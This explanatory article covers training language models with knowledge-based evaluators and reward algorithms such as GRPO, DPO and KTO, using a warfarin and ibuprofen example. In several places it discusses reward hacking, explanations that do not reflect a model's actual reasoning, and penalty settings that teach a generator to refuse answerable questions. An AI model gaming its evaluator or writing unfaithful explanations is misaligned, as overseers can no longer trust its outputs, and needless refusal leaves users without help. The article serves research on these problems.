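# Using knowledge-based evaluators to provide training rewards for explainable language model outputs

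## What a knowledge-based evaluator is

A knowledge-based evaluator is a program, or a second AI model, that checks a language model's output against an explicit body of knowledge, such as logical rules, a store of facts, a marking scheme or a list of principles. During training, the language model answers a question and explains its answer, the evaluator accepts or rejects the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make acceptable outputs more likely. The open questions are whether this speeds up learning, whether it improves the explanations, and whether the model instead learns to satisfy the evaluator without producing good answers or explanations, known as reward hacking.

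### The training loop

In each round, the language model in training, called the generator here and the policy in papers on reinforcement learning, receives a question and writes several replies, each with an explanation and a final answer. The evaluator, which papers also call a verifier, judge or critic, checks each reply against explicit knowledge, called its standard. It returns a verdict, usually accept or reject, and sometimes a separate verdict for each criterion. A formula turns the verdicts into a number, the reward. The training algorithm then changes the generator's weights, the numerical settings that determine its output, to make replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of evaluator errors, describes the usual version, in which a reply earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the algorithm compares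 it with the other replies to the same question.

Learning from scores on one's own attempts in this way is called reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, somebody instead supplies a question and a good answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce that answer. An evaluator only scores what the generator has written and never shows it a better reply, so if every reply to a question fails, comparing them gives the algorithm nothing to learn from. Developers therefore often run supervised fine-tuning first. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, used about 19,660 medical questions for that stage and kept 5,000 for reinforcement learning.

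The older way to get a reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of replies and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Its predictions serve as the reward. A reward model also has a standard, but nobody has written it down. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, point out that the method typically uses tens of thousands of labels, and that publishing them reveals little about the goals of training because no one can understand so many judgements as a whole.

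In Anthropic's earlier work, its assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and once a user had raised something objectionable, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. This happened because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. No document contained a rule in favour of evasion, so nobody could fix the behaviour by deleting one. Anthropic's stated aim for written principles, which *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) quotes, is that people can "easily specify, inspect, and understand" what the system follows.

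### An example: warfarin and ibuprofen

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether ibuprofen is all right for back pain. Ibuprofen is one of the non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, or NSAIDs. Britain's health service gives its advice in the NHS's *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, a page last reviewed in April 2022: do not take ibuprofen with warfarin unless a doctor has agreed, because it increases the chance of bleeding, and take paracetamol instead, at the lowest dose that controls the pain. A Danish study of 51,794 patients, *Bleeding risk using non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs with anticoagulants after venous thromboembolism* (2025), gives an idea of the size of the risk. Patients on anticoagulant tablets had hospital-diagnosed bleeding at 1.79 times the usual rate while they were using ibuprofen. (The figure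 covers oral anticoagulants generally, not warfarin alone.)

A good reply might tell the patient not to take ibuprofen unless a doctor agrees. It might explain that ibuprofen can cause stomach ulcers and impairs the platelets that help blood clot, while warfarin makes any bleeding harder to stop. It might also recommend paracetamol, with a warning about taking more than four 500 mg tablets a day for longer than a few days. How an evaluator scores that reply depends greatly on the form of its standard.

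### Four kinds of standard

**Formal rules** are the strictest kind. A solver is a program that works out whether a set of statements can all hold at once, and a proof checker confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the ones before. A rule for the warfarin question already exists in draft. HL7's *Use Case*, from an organisation that sets standards for health data, lays it out as a chain of conditions:

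- If the NSAID is diclofenac applied to the skin or eyes, no special precautions apply.
- Otherwise, if the patient also takes misoprostol or a proton pump inhibitor, which protect the stomach, the prescriber should assess the risk and act if necessary.
- Without that protection, if the patient is over 65, has had an ulcer or bleeding in the upper gut, or takes certain other drugs, the prescriber should use the NSAID only if the benefit outweighs the risk.

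A machine-readable version, HL7's *Warfarin NSAIDs Order Sign Recommendation*, uses coded lists of drugs and conditions instead of words and runs when a prescriber signs an order. An evaluator built on it would reject a reply that told an unprotected 70-year-old to go ahead. It would not check the sentence about platelets, and it would lack one of its inputs if the patient had not mentioned their age.

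A knowledge-based evaluator also cannot read prose, so something must first translate the reply into the terms its rules use. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work that joins neural networks to symbolic reasoning, counts consistent translation among the main unsolved difficulties. Gupta and Joshi make the same point about Lean, a widely used proof checker. Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement captures the problem somebody meant to pose.

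**Knowledge graphs and fact collections** hold statements about the world. A knowledge graph stores each statement as a triple of two entities and the relation between them, such as (ibuprofen, is a, NSAID) or (NSAID, increases risk of, gastrointestinal bleeding). A chain of triples forms a path from question to answer. Kansal and Jha use a graph built on the Unified Medical Language System, a standard collection of medical terms and relations. They generate each training question from a path, and part of the reward measures how many of the path's entities appear in the generator's reasoning.

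For the warfarin reply, such an evaluator would look for ibuprofen, NSAIDs, platelets and bleeding. The check takes little compute and needs no human marker, but it is crude. A reply asserting that NSAIDs do *not* cause bleeding mentions the same entities and would get the same path score. Kansal and Jha reward the final answer separately, which should catch many such cases. A store of facts also has gaps. One compiled before 2025 would lack the Danish figure, so the evaluator would find no support for a reply that quoted it correctly.

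**Written rubrics** list what a good answer to a particular question, or kind of question, should contain, with a weight for each criterion. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define the reward as the weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. A rubric for the warfarin question might give five points for advising against ibuprofen without a doctor's agreement, three for naming bleeding as the danger, two for suggesting paracetamol with its dose limit, and one for wording a patient could follow. The other kinds of standard don't cover that last criterion, but a rubric covers only what its author thought of.

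**General principles** apply to every question. Bai and colleagues used about ten, written in plain English. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how well a single principle would work, roughly "do what's best for humanity". An evaluator told to choose the less harmful of two replies to the warfarin question should prefer the one with the warning. But the principle doesn't mention that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, so the evaluator has to know this already. An evaluator that doesn't can apply the principle correctly and still choose the wrong reply.

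These kinds overlap. Shan and Shao treat principles and rubrics as the same object at different levels of generality. A constitution, their term for a fixed set of principles, sets out the criteria before any question arrives, and a rubric narrows them to the question at hand. In practice, who does the checking matters more. A computer can execute HL7's rule directly, but "wording a patient could follow" needs a reader, and in most systems the reader is another language model. Its verdict depends on both the written criterion and what that model learned in its own training, and Shan and Shao note that the wording and layout of a rubric can shift the scores. Using a language model as the judge therefore brings back some of the implicit standard that the method was supposed to remove. Formal and graph-based evaluators have the same weakness wherever a language model translates the reply for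 them.

Even when the standard is written down, someone still has to choose which standard to use. Suppose a reply tells a patient on a proton pump inhibitor that a few days of ibuprofen may be acceptable after weighing the risks. The reply might well pass HL7's rule, which is written for prescribers and calls for an assessment in that case. The same reply fails against the NHS page, which is written for patients, because no doctor has agreed to the ibuprofen.

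### What there is to check in an explanation

"The explanation was good" can mean at least five things, and a reply can fail on one while passing the others.

| Property | What it asks | A warfarin reply that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | Are the statements true? | It states that ibuprofen helps blood to clot. |
| Logical validity | Does the conclusion follow from the reasons? | It describes the bleeding risk accurately, then concludes that the combination is safe. |
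| Completeness | Does it include what the reader needs? | It recommends paracetamol and omits the dose limit. |
| Legibility | Can the reader follow and check it? | It answers a patient in the language of a pharmacology journal. |
| Faithfulness | Does it reflect what produced the answer? | It cites platelets, but the generator answered "no" because questions about mixing two drugs usually have that answer. |

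Solvers are best at checking logical validity, and fact stores are best at checking factual correctness. Evaluators mostly use rubrics to check completeness and legibility. An evaluator that has only the text can check at most these four properties, and most check fewer.

An evaluator that reads only the reply cannot judge faithfulness, because two generators could write the same reply word for word, one by working through the pharmacology and the other by a shortcut. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates faithfulness from plausibility because a fluent and persuasive explanation may still miss the computations that influenced the output. The same problem applies to chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) gathers evidence that this text often reads like a logical derivation but omits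 factors that affected the answer.

Neither the correctness nor the clarity of an explanation shows whether it is faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a test set for faithfulness, instructs its judges to keep correctness and faithfulness separate, and a model could reason from a false belief and report it honestly. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) describes legibility as how comprehensible the reasoning is, and faithfulness as how much the model uses it. To find out whether the generator uses its reasoning, an experimenter has to intervene, for example by altering the reasoning partway through and seeing whether the answer changes. Even this evidence is indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that nobody can observe the decision process directly, and that the available proxies rest on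 different assumptions and may capture different things.

### Where the method came from

Programs have long separated proposing solutions from checking them. In a generate-and-test program, one part proposes candidate solutions and another rejects those that break the rules. The rules came from symbolic AI, which relies on logic and hand-written knowledge. According to Yang and colleagues, symbolic AI laid the foundation of AI research before the 1990s but then struggled with scale and noisy input. The generate-and-test design has a new use with language models, which propose solutions fluently but reason unreliably. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues proposed "LLM-Modulo" frameworks, in which a language model suggests plans and external verifiers test them. This testing doesn't change the model, so it keeps proposing the same share of bad plans. A further step is to train the model on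 the verifiers' verdicts.

In 2022, Constitutional AI used written principles to guide AI feedback, an approach Shan and Shao credit it with pioneering. In the first stage, a model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, criticised its answers using a principle, and rewrote them. Supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten answers followed. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of replies under a principle, and its choices trained a preference model that supplied the reward. This preference model was still a learned network, but the standard behind its judgements of harm was written down. Judgements of helpfulness continued to come from human labels. Bai and colleagues admit they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way.

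The idea that a critic should judge an agent's explanation as well as its behaviour comes from separate work on agents that were not language models. In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) imagine a self-driving car that learns its goals from recorded drives in which the driver always stops for a person walking dogs. Several goals fit this behaviour: stopping for people, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object. A car that learns to stop only for people with dogs will behave perfectly in every recorded situation but may fail to stop for a dog on its own.

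The car's explanation reveals the fault earlier. When the critic asks what drives the reward in the familiar scene, the car reports how much weight each feature has, and dogs by themselves have little. The critic rejects this explanation, the car offers one from another candidate goal, and the critic picks the better of the two. The algorithm then discards every goal that would not have produced the preferred explanation. In an idealised case, each choice halves the remaining possibilities, so seven choices would eliminate about 99% of them. The proof assumes random explanations, however, and this may not hold in practice.

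In the simulated version of this problem, the car that learned from recordings alone scored −4.19 on average. With feedback on explanations, it scored −2.01, where −2.00 was the best possible. The result depended heavily on the kind of explanation. With saliency maps, which show how strongly a feature matters but not in which direction, the score fell to −15.6, far worse than with no explanations.

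*Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, a 2024 follow-up by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, turned this into a general framework. The agent explains its behaviour, and a critic (a person or an automated function) signals whether the behaviour and the explanation are acceptable. Rejecting either one prompts further feedback. The paper left natural-language explanations for future work, and the analogy with language models is weaker for these. The car's feature weights come directly from its learned reward function, so rejecting the explanation means rejecting the goal. A language model's written explanation isn't guaranteed to reflect whatever produced its answer, so the generator may learn to change only the explanation.

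*RLSF* (Jha, Jana et al., 2024), short for reinforcement learning via symbolic feedback, uses solvers, provers, compilers and knowledge bases to train language models. These tools return a certificate that records what is wrong with an output. A compiler, for instance, identifies the faulty line of a program, so training can penalize that line instead of the whole program. The method requires output in a formal language, so it can't evaluate the warfarin reply unless something first translates the reply into one.

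Training with automatic checkers is now commonly called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Gupta and Joshi trace the name to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to the model DeepSeek-R1, and they report that most open reasoning models now rely on it. Developers are extending the method from mathematics and code to medicine, science and open-ended writing. In these newer areas, they use rubrics and language-model judges to check outputs, and both the criteria and the verdicts can be wrong.

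## How acceptance or rejection becomes a training signal

A training algorithm turns an evaluator's verdict into changes to the generator's weights. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole reply. From this the algorithm calculates a gradient, which shows how to adjust each weight slightly to make the reply more likely or, by moving the weights the opposite way, less likely.

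*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, describes supervised fine-tuning and several kinds of reinforcement learning as methods that multiply a reply's gradient by a coefficient. The coefficient is always 1 in supervised fine-tuning, while in the other methods it depends on the evaluator's verdicts. A positive coefficient makes the reply more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero has no effect. So in the simplest setups, the evaluator affects the weights only through one number per reply, however detailed its reasons were.

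### Imitating accepted replies

In rejection sampling, the generator writes several replies, the evaluator accepts some, and supervised fine-tuning trains the generator to imitate the accepted ones. Accepted replies get a coefficient of 1 and rejected replies get 0.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a six-billion-parameter model on its own explanations. They put about ten worked examples in the prompt and had the model write an explanation and an answer for every question in a training set. They kept the explanations that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and used the improved model to write the next batch. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model reached 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a model 30 times larger that was trained to answer without explanations.

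The filter in STaR checks only the final answer. If a reply about warfarin claimed that ibuprofen helps blood to clot but correctly advised against taking it, the reply would enter the training set with the false claim intact. Zelikman and colleagues assume that explanations leading to right answers are better than those leading to wrong ones. That seems reasonable on average, but CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a random guess passes the filter a fifth of the time, whatever explanation accompanies it.

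Rejection sampling also discards failed outputs, so a question that the generator never solves contributes nothing to training. In STaR, progress eventually stopped for this reason. The paper's workaround, called rationalization, is to give the model the correct answer as a hint, ask for an explanation that leads to it, and delete the hint before training. This adds hard questions to the training set, but it also trains the model on explanations that it worked out backwards from a known answer and wrote as if it had reasoned forwards, which is a doubtful way to get faithful explanations.

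The version of the generator that produces the replies also matters. *DeepSeekMath* compared sampling every reply from the starting model with sampling from the current one. The two methods did about equally well early in training, but sampling from the current model did clearly better later, as its replies came to differ more from the starting model's.

### Pairs of accepted and rejected replies

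Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, uses the rejected replies as well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for human preferences, but an evaluator can supply the pairs by accepting one reply to a question and rejecting another. For each reply, the algorithm computes a log-ratio: the logarithm of the reply's probability under the current generator divided by its probability under the starting model. Training then minimises this loss:

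loss = −log σ(β × (log-ratio of accepted reply − log-ratio of rejected reply))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the method keeps the generator close to its starting point. The gradient raises the probability of the accepted reply and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the generator currently ranks more wrongly. At the start both log-ratios are zero, so the weight is one half. It falls towards zero once the generator strongly favours the accepted reply. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

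A pair records which reply is better, but not by how much or how good either reply is overall. Adding the same amount to the reward of every reply to a question changes neither the preferences nor the best achievable model. A bad reply paired with a terrible one therefore looks the same as a good reply paired with a mediocre one. Pairs built from accept/reject verdicts avoid this confusion because the preferred reply has always passed, but they need both verdicts on the same question. One acceptance and three rejections make three pairs, while four rejections make none.

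### Single replies with a label

Most evaluators judge one reply at a time, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) can train on those labels without pairing them. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) takes the shape of its loss from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. The method uses the same log-ratio as DPO but compares it with a reference point that estimates how far the generator has moved from the starting model overall. If training raises an accepted reply's probability only by shifting the model's output in general, the reference point rises too and the loss doesn't improve, so the generator has to learn something more specific to accepted replies.

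KTO doesn't need accepted and rejected replies in pairs, so it can train on imbalanced data. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the accepted examples when training a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, leaving about one acceptance for every ten rejections. To compensate, they gave each accepted example about 13 times the weight of a rejected one, and the model still outperformed one trained with DPO.

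KTO's loss also flattens out at the extremes, so an example has almost no effect once the generator's probability for it has moved very far in either direction. If the probability of an accepted reply has become extremely low, the evaluator may have labelled the reply wrongly, in which case ignoring it is useful. But the reply may also be a hard example that the generator should learn from. KTO treats both cases the same way, and Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge the risk of underfitting.

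### Comparing replies within a group

GRPO belongs to the family of policy gradient methods, which sample replies from the current generator, score them, and adjust their probabilities in proportion to how much better or worse than expected they did. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often about as large as the generator, to estimate what to expect. GRPO uses the average reward of the other attempts at the same question, with the attempt itself included:

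advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the generator writes four replies to the warfarin question and the evaluator accepts one. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The accepted reply lies 0.75 above the mean and each rejected reply lies 0.25 below it. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Dividing by it gives the accepted reply an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected reply about −0.58. (If the software divides by one less than the group size when computing the standard deviation, the figures are +1.5 and −0.5.)

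GRPO gives every token in a reply the same advantage when the only reward is a final verdict. If one of the rejected replies contained a good sentence about paracetamol, the update would lower the probability of that sentence along with the rest of the reply. Training relies on averaging over many groups to correct this. If the evaluator's verdicts depend on such sentences, they should appear more often in accepted replies than in rejected ones, and the updates should make them more likely overall.

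The advantages always add up to zero, so a rare success gets a large positive advantage. With one acceptance in eight, the accepted reply gets +2.65 and each rejected one gets −0.38. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that, with accept/reject rewards, GRPO in effect contrasts every accepted reply with every rejected one. GRPO therefore somewhat resembles DPO on all available pairs, although a later example shows that the two are not equivalent. GRPO has no independent check on the evaluator's verdicts, and Gupta and Joshi note that it amplifies whatever the evaluator accepts, including false acceptances.

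**Unanimous groups.** If the evaluator accepts all four replies or rejects all four, every reward equals the mean. The numerator of the advantage is zero for every reply, and so is the standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, define the resulting 0/0 as zero, and practical implementations often add a small constant to the denominator. Either way the reward produces no gradient. The four methods differ in how they handle this case:

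| Method | One accepted, three rejected | All four rejected | All four accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Imitates the accepted reply | No update | Imitates all four |
| DPO | Learns from three pairs | No update | No update |
| KTO | Raises one, lowers three | Lowers all four | Raises all four |
| GRPO | Raises one, lowers three | No update | No update |

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the GRPO update for one question equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by the difference between the average gradient of the accepted replies and the average gradient of the rejected ones. With *k* acceptances among *G* replies, the standard deviation is √(*k*(*G* − *k*)) ÷ *G*. For a group of four, it is 0.5 when the evaluator accepts two replies, 0.433 when it accepts one or three, and zero when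 it accepts all or none.

Unanimous groups are common. Fewer than 1% of groups of eight are unanimous if the generator passes half the time, but about 66% are if it passes 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick give an overall figure of 44% for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates. They also calculate that for a group's expected update to reach 95% of its large-group value, the group needs 11 replies on a question the generator solves half the time and 69 on one it solves 5% of the time. A fixed group size therefore tends to waste computation. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives an example in which eight attempts at a hard question all fail and contribute nothing, while an easier question gets more attempts than it needs.

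DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out unanimous groups and samples more questions to replace them. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation, which changes how much each question counts. A group with one acceptance in eight gets 66% of the weight of an evenly split group under GRPO, but 44% under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO's developers see the extra weight on very hard and very easy questions as a bias. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, however, GRPO improved on the hardest questions where Dr. GRPO stalled, so the extra weight may be useful when the aim is to improve on those questions.

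Vojnovic and Yun show that when a group has only two replies, the one with the higher reward always gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore produce the same update as rewards of 0.51 and 0.50, so a detailed scoring scheme has no benefit beyond ranking the two replies.

Advantages in larger groups keep some information about how far apart two rewards are, but they also depend on the other replies in the group. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives the example of two replies with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. In a group of their own, their advantages differ by 2. When two more replies with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2 join the group, that difference shrinks to about 0.9. DPO would treat the original pair identically in both cases.

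Small groups can still work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a paper, *It Takes Two*, in which groups of two matched groups of 16 with an eighth of the generation compute. According to the guide, this works best when the generator passes 30–70% of the time. At a 10% pass rate, both outputs would fail in 81% of pairs.

### Turning a rubric into one reward

So far the evaluator has returned a single verdict. With a rubric it returns one per criterion, and something has to combine them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the company Scale AI, use criteria with positive weights for things a reply should do and negative weights for faults. Their formula is:

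reward = (weights of positive criteria met + sizes of negative weights for faults avoided) ÷ (sizes of all weights added together)

Take a short rubric for the warfarin question:

- 5 for advising against ibuprofen unless a doctor agrees
- 3 for naming bleeding as the danger
- −2 for saying something false about how either drug works

A reply that only advises against ibuprofen, and says nothing false, earns 5 points for the advice and 2 for avoiding false statements. Its reward is 7 ÷ 10, or 0.7. An empty reply also says nothing false, so its reward is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2.

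The rubric gives a blank page 0.2 because it awards credit for avoiding faults, but this doesn't affect training with GRPO. Compared with subtracting 2 points for the fault, awarding credit for avoiding it adds the same constant to the score of every reply in a group, and GRPO removes that constant when it subtracts the group mean. The constant would matter in a system that accepted every reply above a fixed score or compared scores between questions.

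The weights matter more. A reply that advises against ibuprofen, names bleeding as the danger, and then claims that ibuprofen helps blood to clot scores 0.8, which is higher than the score of the shorter reply that contained nothing false. Whoever wrote this rubric has, perhaps without noticing, given more weight to naming the danger than to avoiding a false statement.

Negative criteria may also be scarce in practice. Mahmoud and colleagues included them in the formula, but every criterion in their training data had a positive weight. They classified 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something in the reply, while only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out.

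### Summing criteria or requiring all of them

An evaluator can give partial credit with a weighted sum, or it can accept a reply only if it meets every criterion. Suppose four replies score 1.0, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2 on the warfarin rubric. If the rewards are the weighted sums, GRPO gives the replies advantages of about +1.22, +0.17, +0.17 and −1.57. If the evaluator requires every criterion, only the first reply passes, and the advantages are about +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Training then discourages the two sound but incomplete replies exactly as much as the empty reply that scored 0.2.

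Partial credit also produces fewer unanimous groups, which helps when the generator rarely meets every criterion. But meeting one criterion can make up for failing an unrelated one. A reply that names bleeding and says nothing false, but tells the patient to go ahead with the ibuprofen, scores 0.5. A reply that gives the right advice with a false account of the drugs also scores 0.5. Because training uses only the total score, it rewards both replies equally.

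Systems can mix the approaches. Under the grading instructions in the Scale AI study, the judge should mark a criterion with several parts as met only if the reply satisfies all of them, and the formula then adds up the criteria. Writing "names bleeding and explains the effect on platelets" as one criterion therefore requires both, while splitting it in two allows partial credit. In practice, the judges used for training often gave credit when a reply satisfied only some of the parts. Such cases made up 36% of the credits that the study counted as incorrect. Systems can also multiply scores, as some evaluators of step-by-step reasoning do. Ten steps that each score 0.9 then give the reply a score of about 0.35, and one step that scores zero reduces the reply's score to zero.

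Shan and Shao describe systems that keep a separate score for each criterion, or turn the scores into preferences between replies for DPO, instead of reducing the evaluator's verdicts to a single number. Keeping the scores separate preserves the reason for a low score, but the training algorithm still needs a rule for weighing the criteria against each other.

### Rewarding the explanation only when the answer is right

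Suppose an evaluator gives 1 point for a correct final answer and up to 1 for the explanation. Adding the two scores gives a wrong answer with an excellent explanation the same total as a right answer with a useless one. A persuasive case for taking ibuprofen with warfarin could then score as high as correct advice that is poorly explained.

Gating removes this problem by counting the explanation's score only when the answer is correct. The wrong answer now gets 0, and the right answer gets 1 with a useless explanation or 2 with an excellent one. Gating suits a medical question like this one because a good argument for dangerous advice is worse than no argument.

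Gating has a drawback on hard questions. If all four answers are wrong, all four replies get zero reward and GRPO has no training signal, even if one reply was nearly all correct until a mistake in the last step. An ungated reward would have favoured that reply. Gating also depends heavily on the answer check, because rejecting a correct answer erases the credit for a good explanation.

Some developers leave out such extra rewards. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) trains on mathematics with a reward for correctness alone, on the grounds that rewarding a particular format can hinder exploration. This keeps the signal simple, but all correct answers then receive the same reward, however good their explanations are.

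### Penalising rejection more than rewarding acceptance

A developer who cares more about avoiding bad medical advice than about giving good advice might set the reward at +1 for acceptance and −2 for rejection. This has no effect in standard GRPO, which subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one of four outputs is accepted, the rewards +1, −2, −2 and −2 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its updates become three times as large, but the balance between acceptance and rejection stays the same.

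The penalty for a wrong answer does matter when the generator can also decline to answer. Suppose one of four replies is correct, one declines and tells the patient to ask a pharmacist, and two are wrong. If the correct reply scores +1 and the others score 0, GRPO gives the cautious reply an advantage of −0.58, which discourages it. If wrong replies score −2 instead, the cautious reply's advantage becomes +0.58, which encourages it. Without normalisation, this second set of scores makes answering worthwhile only when the generator is right more than two-thirds of the time. Too large a penalty would therefore teach the generator to refuse questions it could usually answer.

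In KTO, the developer can weight the two verdicts directly. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally got the best results when accepted examples counted for between 1 and 1.5 times as much in total as rejected ones. Halving the weight on accepted examples cut one model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 52.6 to 30.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest favouring rejections for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding harm matters more. Their benchmarks mostly measured whether models produced right answers, so the results are of little help in deciding how to weight verdicts on safety-critical explanations.

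### Limiting drift from the starting model

Many systems subtract a penalty from the reward as the generator moves away from its starting model. They usually measure this distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same text. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the generator near the kind of text on which a learned reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

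For the standard version of this objective, the best possible generator has a simple form:

new probability of a reply ∝ starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a generator passes 25% of the time, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The optimum passes about 71% of the time if β is 0.5, and more than 99.9% of the time if β is 0.1.

Under this formula, two accepted replies have the same reward, so their probabilities grow by the same factor. Suppose the generator starts out writing a muddled explanation three times as often as a clear one. If the evaluator accepts both, that ratio is unchanged at the optimum. In theory, accept/reject training therefore improves only the qualities that affect the verdict. In practice, training uses limited samples, and the ratio can drift in either direction.

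*DeepSeekMath* adds GRPO's penalty directly to the training objective instead of subtracting it from the reward. Its experiment with 64 sampled replies per question used a penalty strength of 0.04. Vojnovic and Yun show that the optimum in GRPO multiplies the starting model's probabilities by a different function of the reward, though equally rewarded replies still keep their relative frequencies. They also suggest that at a strength of 0.04, the reward will mostly outweigh the starting model's preferences.

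Recent work on mathematical reasoning often drops the penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* and *AgentMath* (2025) leave it out to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains against a rule-based verifier, also omits it. All three keep clipping, which limits how much a single round of training gains from changing a token's probability but does not stop drift over many rounds. Dropping the penalty makes more sense when the evaluator compares final answers by rule, because that check doesn't usually become less accurate as the generator's style changes. A language model that judges explanations might become less accurate, so the original argument for the penalty still applies to it.

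### Marks on steps and tokens

A process reward scores each step of a reply, which helps locate errors that a single verdict on the whole reply can't pinpoint. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, a second model scores every step of every reply in the group, and the algorithm normalises those scores using their overall mean and standard deviation. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps.

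Suppose a reply about warfarin has three steps: an accurate statement about bleeding, a false claim about clotting and a wrong conclusion, with normalised scores of +1, −1 and −1. Each token gets its own step's score plus the scores of all later steps, so tokens in the first step get −1, those in the second −2 and those in the third −1. The false claim rightly gets the largest penalty, but the accurate opening is also penalised for the errors after it. This makes sense in a mathematical argument, where an early choice can lead to a dead end, but less so for a true sentence that happened to come before a false one.

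In *DeepSeekMath*'s experiments on two mathematics benchmarks, scoring each step worked better than giving a single score at the end. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of training with feedback in ordinary language, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) agree that step scores assign credit more precisely. They add that such scores are expensive to collect and hard to define where nobody can say whether an intermediate step is correct. *DeepSeekMath* also cites an error rate of about 20% in PRM800K, a well-known set of step judgements by trained annotators, so even careful labels contain mistakes.

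Feedback from formal tools can apply to individual tokens, as when RLSF uses the faulty line that a compiler reports. A fact checker might similarly mark the words "helps blood to clot" in a reply about warfarin. It could not mark a missing dose limit this way, because the reply contains no tokens for it.

### Written critiques

A critique such as "You recommended paracetamol without giving the maximum dose" identifies an omission and implies the correction. Converting it to a reward of 0 discards both. Tayal and colleagues order training methods from those that keep the most of this feedback to those that keep the least: training the generator on the full text of critiques, using feedback only to choose which replies to imitate, scoring steps, and comparing pairs of replies by preference.

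To train on critiques, a developer collects a question, a critique of a first answer, and a revised answer for each example. In early work, developers trained the generator to produce the revised answer from the question alone. As in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the generator learns from a better answer, but not from the critique that prompted the change. The first stage of Constitutional AI works in much the same way, since it fine-tunes the model on revised answers.

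Later methods keep the critique in the input so the generator can learn which kinds of correction resolve which kinds of critique. In principle, this gives the generator far more to learn from than an accept/reject verdict. Unlike with GRPO, the generator can also learn from a question on which every attempt failed, provided someone or something can write an acceptable revision. But it may learn to follow critiques even when they are wrong. If the evaluator's fact store is outdated, a critique might call for deleting a correct figure, and a generator trained to follow every critique would delete it.

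## Theory and noise experiments on learning speed

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) ask whether an evaluator's mistakes only delay learning or also leave the generator worse in the end. In their mathematical model of GRPO, random errors only delay learning, provided the evaluator accepts good replies more often than bad ones. Experiments mostly match the model's predictions about the direction of learning, but match less well on how much harm the errors do. Systematic errors can ruin training even if they are rare at first.

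### Youden's index

The model sums up an evaluator in one number, Youden's index or J, which comes from a 1950 paper on rating diagnostic tests. It is the share of good replies the evaluator accepts minus the share of bad replies it accepts:

J = 1 − false-rejection rate − false-acceptance rate

A perfect evaluator has a J of 1. An evaluator that approves replies at random has a J of 0, whatever its approval rate, because it is equally likely to approve good and bad replies. A negative J means the evaluator favours bad replies.

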